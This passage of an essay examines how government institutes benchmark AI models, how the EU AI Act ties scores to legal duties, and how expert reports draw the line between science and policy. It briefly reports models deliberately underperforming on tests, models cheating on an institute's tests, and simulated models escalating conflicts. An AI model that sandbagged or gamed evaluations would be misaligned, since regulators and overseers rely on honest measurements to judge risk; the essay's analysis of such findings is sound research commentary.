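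| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

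Almost all of the gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. On those three tests, V4 Pro averages 41% and Opus 4.6 56%. On the other six, V4 Pro averages 88% and Opus 4.6 87%.

CAISI combines the scores with a statistical model much like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. An AI model that is 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro has 800 points, Opus 4.6 has 999 and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance of success and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

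The weights also affect the result. CAISI gives each of the five domains equal weight, and each test equal weight within its domain. The cyber test and the abstract reasoning test each have a domain to themselves, while three mathematics tests share one. Across the nine tests in the table, half the total weight therefore falls on the three tests where V4 Pro does badly. Opus 4.6 leads by 5 percentage points in a plain average of the nine tests, and by 8 when the domains are weighted equally. Equal domain weights are reasonable because they keep three similar mathematics competitions from dominating the average, but other weights could also be reasonable.

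The gap on the three tests has several possible explanations. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known benchmarks. The mathematics tests are also nearly saturated. Or CAISI may have favoured tasks at which American models excel. That last explanation cannot fully account for the gap, because an independent foundation wrote ARC-AGI-2 and V4 Pro fell well behind on it too. No outside group wrote PortBench. Only CAISI has the questions, and it had not published a full description of the test when it released the scores.

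CAISI partly answered the charge of selection by stating that it had committed to its benchmarks beforehand and did not pick them based on the results. If readers believe it, that rules out the crudest form of bias, and CAISI could remove the doubt by publishing the list before each evaluation. The list may still have suited American models from the start. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, which shows that it had set up the model properly.

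Only GPT-5.4 mini met CAISI's stated criteria for a comparable American model, and V4 Pro cost less to run on five of the seven tests that allowed a comparison. An agency bent on promoting American products would have left this finding out. CAISI's main cost finding in 2025 favoured the American side, and it reported the opposite result just as plainly this time.

Politicians can still use the result selectively. In *CAISI Letter*, US senator Budd (2026) cited the V4 Pro evaluation and also wrote of helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". That evaluation measured capability and cost, and contained no findings about safety.

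### Comparing Kimi K3 with models nobody can buy

In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, within a week of its release. On ExploitBench, a public test of 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps, on average Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached 28.5.

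The two institutes did not name the American models and tested them with safeguards switched off. CAISI (2026) explains that this measures the most the models can do, and that the versions on sale have the safeguards on. This was the right method for comparing capability. But a minister worried about criminals needs to know what criminals can get hold of, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The Chinese model could therefore be more dangerous in practice than the American ones, despite scoring less than half as much.

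University researchers could not repeat the comparison, even though ExploitBench is public, because ordinary customers cannot switch off the American models' safeguards. CAISI's overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 also relies on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' ratings draw on more tests. CAISI discloses this and gives the rating a wider margin of error, but the margin does not account for the possibility that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at this one kind of task.

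### How closely do official testers agree?

Government testers' scores also depend on how they set up the tests. CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified results tend to be lower than other testers', probably because it uses different instructions, agent software and limits on how much text a model may process.

Official guidance tries to reduce such differences. In early 2026 NIST asked for comments on a draft, AI 800-2. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the draft as a response to the lack of consistent practice. The draft gives voluntary advice on choosing a goal and a benchmark, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to take account of Princeton researchers' work on the reliability of AI agents.

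A companion document, AI 800-3, deals with statistics. NIST analysed results from 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, with a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. In many cases, the method measured the uncertainty of a score more precisely than the usual formulas do. It also separates a model's accuracy on the test's own questions from its accuracy on the larger pool of questions they represent. An assessment report usually needs the second figure.

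The international network of institutes has also run joint tests. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it made false statements about a supplied text. Singapore led the second exercise, in which institutes from nine members, including Japan, Kenya and the EU, gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. Safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. The institutes also had another AI model mark the answers, and its agreement with human markers varied.

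That is useful evidence about marking, but not a simple measure of agreement between testers, because different institutes handled different languages. A lower score in Telugu than in French could reflect the model, the translation or the markers. The third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents that might leak private data, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Its organisers concentrated on problems of method and played down the scores.

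Separate work in 2026 gave a better sign of agreement. CAISI (2026) found that the cyber skills of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, were similar to those of Opus 4.6. AISI found the same using 70 narrow cyber tests. The two institutes work closely together and may share methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected institutes would be. On the longer simulated attack, AISI placed GLM-5.2 nearer the older Opus 4.5, so the result depended more on the kind of task than on which institute ran the tests.

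The network now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes tests of agents, attacks on safeguards and the interpretation of results. The first two exclusions are mostly a division of labour, since other guides cover agents. But interpretation is the stage at which national interests matter most. Two institutes could follow the document exactly and obtain the same 46% on ARC-AGI-2, yet one could describe the score as rapid progress and the other as proof of foreign weakness.

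### What secrecy and national interest do to the evidence

Government testers have better access than university researchers. They can test some models before release and with safeguards off, and they have staff who can legally handle questions about weapons. But AISI depends largely on the cooperation of the companies it tests, which gives it a reason to be discreet about them. Outsiders can't tell how much this affects what it publishes.

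Governments also set the institutes' priorities and can change them. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI. By October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) called its American partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The British government also has its own interest in AI. Its press release for the trends report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), describes AI as central to the government's "mission of national renewal".

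Governments can keep their evaluation rules secret as well as their test questions. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but did not publish it. Although withholding questions about biological weapons prevents misuse, withholding the general criteria by which officials judge a model mostly prevents criticism.

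Assessment writers can allow for these interests by giving more trust to findings that run against them, such as CAISI's report that V4 Pro was cheaper or AISI's discovery that models had cheated on its own tests. A comparison that favours the tester's country needs support from someone else. Anyone can download V4 Pro, so a laboratory in India or Brazil could repeat the six tests on which the model matched Opus 4.6. The tests that put it months behind are harder to repeat, though the organisers of ARC-AGI-2 could rerun theirs, and the cyber challenges come from a public platform. CAISI could let another country's institute run the PortBench questions under an agreement not to release them.

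### When a score has legal consequences

In the EU, a benchmark result can affect a company's legal duties. The AI Act imposes extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act lists benchmarks as one way to assess this. It also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has such capabilities, though the developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding that threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results, the number of users and the model's degree of autonomy.

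Developers of models in this group must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission's AI Office may run its own evaluations and demand access to a model, including its source code. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act sets no pass mark. Legislators preferred to count arithmetic operations, which is understandable because a model can reach a pass mark by luck. Suppose the Commission designated every model that scored at least 70% on a 200-question test. A model with a true ability of 68% would reach the mark about 30% of the time. With 2,000 questions, the chance would fall to about 3%. An assessment report can give a score with its margin of error and let readers judge, but a regulator has to decide whether to designate the model.

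The definition also creates a problem because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro matches those models on the three mathematics tests in CAISI's table but falls far short of them on PortBench. Whether a model like it had high-impact capabilities would therefore depend on which tests the Commission chose, and the developer's lawyers would dispute that choice. Researchers can treat construct validity as a matter of degree, but in that dispute it would become a question of whether the Commission had exceeded its powers.

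Companies normally want high scores, but when scores have legal consequences, a developer hoping to avoid extra duties would want a low one. AISI has found that models can deliberately underperform when told to, and that its methods for detecting this became less accurate on a larger model with a more complicated task. A regulator would therefore need to run the test itself or supervise it closely. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models addresses part of the problem. It calls for evaluations whose results are sound, reproducible and applicable to real conditions, and for testers to guard against models that hide their abilities.

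A state tester can keep its questions secret when it is only informing the public, but a company facing a fine can demand to see the evidence against it, and a court would probably want to see the questions too. The Commission could prepare several equally difficult sets of questions, use one for each decision and disclose that set to the company if it appealed. Every appeal would use up a set, so the Commission would need to keep writing new ones.

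## Who decides where science ends and policy begins?

An assessment report's writers, reviewers and sponsors decide among themselves which questions count as scientific, and a benchmark enters the report only if it bears on one of those questions. If a company appeals against a decision under the AI Act, judges can rule on whether the Commission had enough evidence, but no court does this for an assessment report.

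Sociologists call drawing this line boundary work, a term from *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983). Philosophers had long looked for an essential feature that separates science from everything else, such as Karl Popper's rule that evidence must be able to refute a scientific theory. Gieryn instead asked how scientists draw the line when they want money, authority or freedom from control. He found that they stress whichever features distinguish science from the rival they face. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, for example, told his audiences that science dealt in useful facts when he was competing with the clergy and in pure theory when his rivals were engineers.

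Gieryn's most relevant case is a 1982 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. The Reagan administration feared that the Soviet army was benefiting from open American research, and the Defense Department had just blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optics conference in San Diego. The academy's panel replied that the government should leave university research unrestricted because it is basic research, which gives a rival army very little. But the panel also wrote that American technology depends on basic research, and hinted that it deserved more money. The panel thus described research as closer to weapons when discussing funding than when discussing controls. Gieryn doesn't accuse the panel of bad faith, because basic knowledge does eventually turn into hardware.

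Bengio and colleagues present the 2026 International AI Safety Report as evidence "to inform critical decisions", and a few pages later state that they make no specific policy recommendations. Both statements are true. By making both, they claim influence over policy while leaving responsibility for it to governments.

### What American regulators learned

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of law and science policy, applied the idea to government agencies. Jasanoff (1987), in *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science*, describes how opponents expose the weak points of a study once a regulator relies on it, and how the regulator then has to rebuild a plausible scientific case for the decision. Scientists, officials and interest groups compete over which parts of the dispute are "science", because the answer determines who gets to settle them. She went further in her 1990 book *The Fifth Branch*.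 As she puts it in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, advisers and officials create the boundary as they give and take advice, so it does not exist in advance.

Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, compares four American cases, three of which show how the line can end up in the wrong place:

- For the sweetener aspartame, three scientists heard evidence in strict isolation from any decision about its use. They wanted more tests on brain tumours. The Food and Drug Administration approved it for some uses anyway.
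- For ozone, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) declared in the 1970s that the meaning of "adverse health effect" was a policy matter outside its science advisers' remit, and was sued. At the next review it let the advisers discuss the question, and they backed its method.
- For Alar, a chemical sprayed on fruit, the advisers in effect took the decision. They judged all the animal studies flawed, which ruled out a prompt ban, so the EPA asked the manufacturer for more tests. Those tests apparently confirmed the cancer risk, and by then the public trusted an environmental group's figures more than the agency's.

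Jasanoff concludes that advisers and officials should work in separate institutions, but that nobody should try to split every question into factual and political parts. Her four cases were chosen to illustrate this argument, so they can't prove it, and she acknowledges that the EPA's ozone analysis had also improved between the two reviews. The Alar case still illustrates the point well, because when the advisers found the data too weak, they were also deciding, in effect, that people would go on eating treated fruit.

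### Organisations that answer to both sides

If the line between science and policy is always negotiable, something has to keep it from moving with every change of government. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, accepts that blurring the line can produce better policy, but warns that too much flexibility could destabilise both science and politics. He proposes an organisation accountable to both.

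*Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) sets three criteria for a boundary organization. It involves people from both science and policy, along with professionals who mediate between them. It is accountable to each side separately. It also helps create "boundary objects", which both sides can use for their own purposes. The report's example is a patent, which a scientist can use to show who made a discovery first and a politician can use to measure what research produces. A benchmark score works the same way. A researcher can use METR's time horizon to compare two models, while a labour minister can use it to judge how soon jobs might change.

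One of the workshop's cases is the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry jointly fund to study air pollution. When industry disputed two major studies that linked fine particles to early deaths, the institute commissioned a reanalysis of the original data. The reanalysis confirmed the main results in 2000. Because both sides funded the institute, neither could easily dismiss it. Governments and AI companies could likewise jointly fund repeat runs of disputed benchmarks.

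An organization that answers to two sides can still be closed. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had a reputation for political neutrality, but a new Republican majority shut it down in 1995 to save money.

### The sea-level range of 2007

The IPCC is accountable to both scientists and governments, and its best-known dispute over caution began with the scientists. In 2001 the panel projected that the sea would rise by 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100. In 2007 it projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of the century, which lowered the top figure by a third.

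The 2007 sea-level range combined several contributions. Seawater expands as it warms, glaciers melt, and the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica gain snow and lose meltwater at the surface. Ice sheets also slide into the sea. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers speeding up, but no model could yet reproduce this well enough to project it, so the range included extra ice flow only at the rate observed from 1993 to 2003. The report labelled the range as excluding "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Its text added that the upper figures would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres if ice flow increased in step with temperature, and that larger values could not be ruled out.

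A rule against printing numbers that no model supports is easy to defend, but it can mislead readers when the omitted number is part of a sum. Leaving out the acceleration gives the same total as assuming it will be zero, so a reader who takes only "59 centimetres" from the table will plan as if someone had shown that it will be zero.

RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, pointed to two more choices that lowered the top figure. The panel projected warming of up to 6.4°C, but calculated sea level only for warming of up to 5.2°C, which took off about 15 centimetres. It also stopped at 2095 instead of 2100, which took off another 5. Undoing both choices and adding the panel's own allowance for ice flow gives

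59 + 15 + 5 + (10 to 20) = 89 to 99 centimetres.

This sum is rough because the adjustments may overlap. Still, authors with the same evidence could have published a top figure of nearly a metre.

O'Reilly (2009) notes that earlier IPCC reports had included figures for West Antarctica. In *The rapid disintegration of projections*, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) used interviews with participants and the panel's documents to examine why the later report gave no estimate for the ice. They found that new research had cast doubt on the old estimates, but also that how the panel selected authors and how those authors worked together had made agreement harder. Climate Central reported more bluntly that the scientists couldn't agree on a value and left it out to reach consensus.

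The panel's defenders can reasonably reply that the scientists reported what they could calculate and were open about what they could not. The panel's 2007 summary explained that the middle of each range was within 10% of the 2001 figure, and that the 2001 ranges would have been similar if the 2001 report had treated uncertainty in the same way. The table's heading stated the exclusion. Another volume of the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) listed the loss of the ice sheets as a "key vulnerability", with an eventual sea-level rise of around 7 metres from Greenland and 5 from West Antarctica.

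Later evidence favours the critics who thought the IPCC's sea-level projections were too low. *Rahmstorf et al. Validate IPCC Temperature Projections, Find Sea Level Rise Underestimated* (dana1981, 2012) describes a study that found the panel's temperature projections accurate but its central sea-level projections well below the observed rise. However, two decades of measurements can't settle what will happen in the 2090s, and some critics overshot. By 2009, according to Climate Central, studies that included melting ice projected a rise of 2.4 to 6.2 feet (roughly 75 to 190 centimetres) by 2100. The best known of these extrapolated from the past relation between temperature and sea level, a method in which the IPCC expressed low confidence in 2013. The panel's highest projection that year, which now allowed for rapid ice flow, was 98 centimetres.

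Someone building a sea wall needs to know the upper end of the range of projected sea-level rise more than the middle. The *Uncertainty* chapter in De Pryck and Hulme's book reports that the IPCC, in later guidance, told authors to describe unlikely extremes where they matter to decisions. In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions. It addressed the poorly understood extreme in a separate sentence, stating with low confidence that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres.

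AI assessors could do the same under their benchmark charts, with one line that names the dangers for which no accepted score exists.

### Approval line by line

Governments had little to do with the missing ice estimate, but they do give final approval to the IPCC's summaries for policymakers. Delegates from the member countries go through each summary and must agree on every sentence. The authors attend and can reject a change that contradicts the chapters. The chapters don't go through this process.

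The *Uncertainty* chapter describes the twelve-day meeting in July and August 2021 that approved the physical science summary. Saudi Arabia objected to a statement that humans had "unequivocally" warmed the climate system. India added that confidence in human influence differed between the air, the sea and the land. The authors insisted that the statement was a fact, and the delegates replaced "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land". Germany pushed for stronger wording, asking why the authors called it only "virtually certain" that land would go on warming more than the ocean surface. They explained that natural variation could temporarily mask the difference, and the substance of both statements stayed the same.

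In April 2014, governments also cut charts from another summary, although nobody had shown the data to be wrong. The charts grouped countries' emissions by income, and governments removed them because the grouping had implications for who should pay to reduce emissions. The charts stayed in the longer report, which far fewer ministers read.

The same thing would probably happen to a benchmark chart that ranked American and Chinese models. If delegates from both countries had to approve a sentence on how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails its American rivals, they might settle on "some months" or fail to agree. Approval would also take time that AI assessors don't have. But a government can't easily disown a sentence it has approved, and neither AI report has that advantage.

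When governments set up the UN's AI panel, they disagreed about how much influence they should have over it. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, recalls that developing countries wanted a loose link that let governments guide the panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, so this is one side's account. He also notes that the resolution let the panel write its own working rules, whereas the IPCC's member governments set its rules.

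The arrangements now differ at almost every stage.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the subject | Governments approve an outline | Bengio's team, after consultation | General Assembly |
| Who reviews the draft | Experts and governments | Specialists, nominated advisers, companies and civil society | No outside review described |
| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | The writers | The panel's members |
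| Who runs the office | UN staff and units that governments fund | A British government institute and Bengio's own institute, Mila | A UN technology office |

By Guston's standard, the 2026 edition is more accountable to scientists than to governments. Governments created the UN panel, but no outside scientists checked its first report. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* questions how well the idea of a boundary organisation fits international bodies, and argues that politics is more likely to intrude on science than the other way round. The 2014 deletions fit that view, but the missing ice estimate does not.

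### What "emerging risks" includes

Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the text of the 2026 edition, and one of their most important choices was to limit it to "emerging risks". This excluded bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, along with the tests for them. The best-known test of social bias, BBQ, asks a model questions about short scenes. In an invented example, a grandmother and her grandson are waiting for a taxi, and the model has to say which of them couldn't use the app. The scene doesn't include that information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks the grandmother has relied on a stereotype. Anthropic has published BBQ scores in its system cards, so the writers would have had data to use. Tests of whether a model repeats private or copyrighted text from its training data also no longer had an obvious place in the report, nor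 did measurements of the electricity an answer uses. The report kept tests of advanced mathematics, long programming tasks, hacking and dangerous biology.

Bengio and colleagues give fair reasons for a narrower report. They say that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other work, including the UN panel's. A report on fewer subjects can also examine each one more closely.

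But the line isn't entirely consistent. The first risk they discuss is AI-generated content for fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, and a criminal doesn't need a frontier model for that. They also kept effects on jobs and human autonomy, which depend as much on how widely people use AI as on what the newest model can do. "Emerging" seems to mean roughly "what this group of experts considers most pressing". That is a legitimate way to choose, but it is a judgement about priorities rather than a finding. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote one of the forewords, set a different priority, writing that for India and the Global South, AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion".

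The UN panel has only partly filled the gap. Its July report mentions discrimination and environmental effects, but its headline chart, like the one in the 2026 edition, includes no test of bias, so a minister who relied on the two charts would not learn that such tests exist.

### A "strictly scientific" mandate

The United Nations panel describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". Governments negotiated that mandate in a resolution that also excludes military AI from the panel's work. There is no scientific reason for the exclusion, since an army's use of a model is as open to study as a hospital's.

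The panel's approach rules out relevant evidence. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries in a simulated crisis. All five models they tested escalated the conflict in ways that were hard to predict. A simulation is weak evidence about a real war, but governments considering such systems would want to know about this finding, which the panel can't report.

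Some tests are relevant to both military and non-military misuse. The panel lists the misuse of biology by "non-State actors" as an important gap in the evidence, but treats the same misuse as outside its mandate where it concerns the military. It may therefore cite a model's score on a virology test in a passage about terrorists but not in one about an army's laboratory, even though the score is the same. Simulated network attacks raise the same difficulty, because spies and criminals use similar methods.

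The panel also goes beyond its mandate by proposing policy, which it is supposed to avoid prescribing. It calls sustained talks between AI developers, governments and scientists "critical" and a UN-based platform "one promising option" for hosting them, but gives no source for either statement. The platform may be a good idea, since the panel describes the existing meetings as partial and ad hoc, but it is still a policy proposal, and it would benefit the UN, which houses the panel.

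### Who is independent of whom?

Both groups of authors stress their independence, and the organisations around them deserve as much attention. Nine of the 14 people in the 2026 edition's secretariat work for the UK AI Security Institute, which also tests models and publishes the results. The other five work for Mila, where Bengio is based. The British state owns the report's copyright. Nothing suggests that these staff altered a finding, but people who organise a review can affect a report without writing any of it, for instance by deciding how long reviewers have.

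Eighteen companies and about 30 civil society organisations reviewed the 2026 draft. At least five of the civil society organisations, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also had someone on the writing team. Another, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry. The report lists the reviewers' names but not their comments, so readers can't tell whether a company such as OpenAI asked for changes to a passage on its own scores. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, including about 78,000 comments on its 2021 physical science volume. The AI report's writers could easily do the same. The report already marks industry sources with an asterisk, and publishing the comments would also let readers see what industry reviewers asked for.

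The UN panel's members promise not to take instructions from any government, but Oweke notes that four of the 40 have their main jobs at large American technology companies. He also reports that governments wanted a group of UN agencies, rather than the UN's technology office, to run the secretariat. According to the panel's report, that office coordinates the secretariat and several agencies supply rapporteurs. The staff who help with drafting are accountable to the panel for content, which is a sensible safeguard. The panel discloses that Germany, Japan, Spain and a private foundation, the Omidyar Network Fund, paid for the work.

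### How much evidence should policy require?

Even a perfectly independent author has to decide when there is enough evidence of a danger to include it in a report, and a government has to decide when there is enough to act. Researchers disagree about how much evidence is enough in either case.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because companies control much of the access that researchers need and some harms are hard to measure. The paper notes that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the oil industry in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by calling for more research. It concludes that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence, and lists 15 aims for such rules, including model registration, independent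 testing, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

The historical comparison shows that a company can have a motive for demanding proof. It is a weaker guide to the strength of the evidence on AI, because by 1965 doctors had years of data linking smoking to lung cancer, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. But the proposed duty to report incidents doesn't depend on the comparison, since it would be useful even if the worst fears proved wrong.

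In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and 19 colleagues (2025) argue that policymakers should prioritize evidence and avoid hype. They also want policy to help produce evidence faster, through testing before release, more openness from companies, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. Much of this is also on Casper's list, and although the two positions look opposed, they differ mostly in emphasis. Bommasani and his colleagues put more weight on the danger of acting on hype, and Casper on the danger of waiting too long. Both Bommasani and Casper were in the writing group of the 2026 edition, which may help explain why its account of the "evidence dilemma" includes both dangers.

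People disagree more sharply about which risks deserve attention. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases or tested theory to base them on. Narayanan advised on the 2026 edition and Kapoor helped to write it, so its contributors included critics of these estimates.

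These critics have a point about benchmarks. If assessors ranked risks only by the strength of the evidence, bias would probably come before loss of human control, because researchers have tested for bias longer and on more systems. The 2026 edition puts loss of control ahead of bias. Bengio and colleagues would answer that severity matters too, and they write that institutions should act in proportion to "severity and likelihood". The label "speculative" can also become outdated, as the Hugging Face incident showed within months of the 2026 edition.

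A simple calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose a measure costs *C* and would prevent a harm of size *H*, which will otherwise occur with probability *p*. The measure is worth its cost if

*p* > *C*/*H*.

If the harm is twice the cost of acting, a government should act only when the probability of harm exceeds 50%. If the harm is a thousand times the cost, 0.1% is enough. Benchmarks and other evidence can help estimate that probability, but the standard of proof depends on how much a society values a lost job, a stereotyped applicant or a life, which evidence can't determine.

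Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody knows *p* for the worst outcomes. Sometimes a decision doesn't require an exact value. If reasonable estimates run from 0.5% to 10%, all of them justify a measure with a threshold of 0.1%, and none justify one with a threshold of 20%. For a measure with a threshold of 2%, the decision depends on which estimate is right. Jasanoff (2005), in *Judgment Under Siege*, regards such indecision as usual, and writes that in many areas of policy "incoherence, not consensus, is the normal epistemological condition". An assessment can at least identify which of a government's decisions depend on the disputed number.

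### Is the boundary always self-serving?

A cynic could conclude from this that experts draw the line wherever it suits them. The theory partly supports this view, since the three aims of boundary work that Gieryn lists all benefit a profession: expanding its authority, excluding rivals and protecting its autonomy.

Some of the AI cases don't fit the claim that experts draw the boundary of science to serve their own interests. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope, and governments, not scientists, barred the UN panel from covering military AI. A narrower scope could also serve experts, by making them look modest and keeping them out of trouble. But if widening and narrowing the scope both count as self-interest, no observation could contradict the claim, and by Popper's rule it would not be scientific. Gieryn argues more carefully that interests influence which description of science people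 choose, but that the descriptions can still be true.

There is also a practical reason to draw a boundary between science and policy. Without one, readers can dismiss any unwelcome number as a political opinion. Pohl (2008), in *From science to policy through transdisciplinary research*, reports that Jasanoff considered drawing the line indispensable, despite her doubts about where it runs, because uncertain decisions would otherwise stall. The UN panel could not write about American and Chinese companies for long if readers took each score as a political move by one side.

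So it makes more sense to judge each line by whether outsiders can check the reasons for it and whether the people who drew it respect it when it is inconvenient. The IPCC gave a reason for its treatment of ice flow in 2007, but that treatment left readers with a misleading total. The UN panel has a good reason for its rule against prescribing policy, but it broke the rule by favouring a UN platform. The line drawn at "emerging risks" has a stated reason but is loosely defined.

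A page at the front of each report could make such checks easy by listing the subjects left out, who decided to leave them out and why, and the main test for each. The entry for bias might take two lines, giving the name of the test, a recent score and a document that covers the subject properly. The General Assembly's resolution might prevent the UN panel from listing military tests, but the panel could still name the governments that asked for the exclusion, if those governments agreed.
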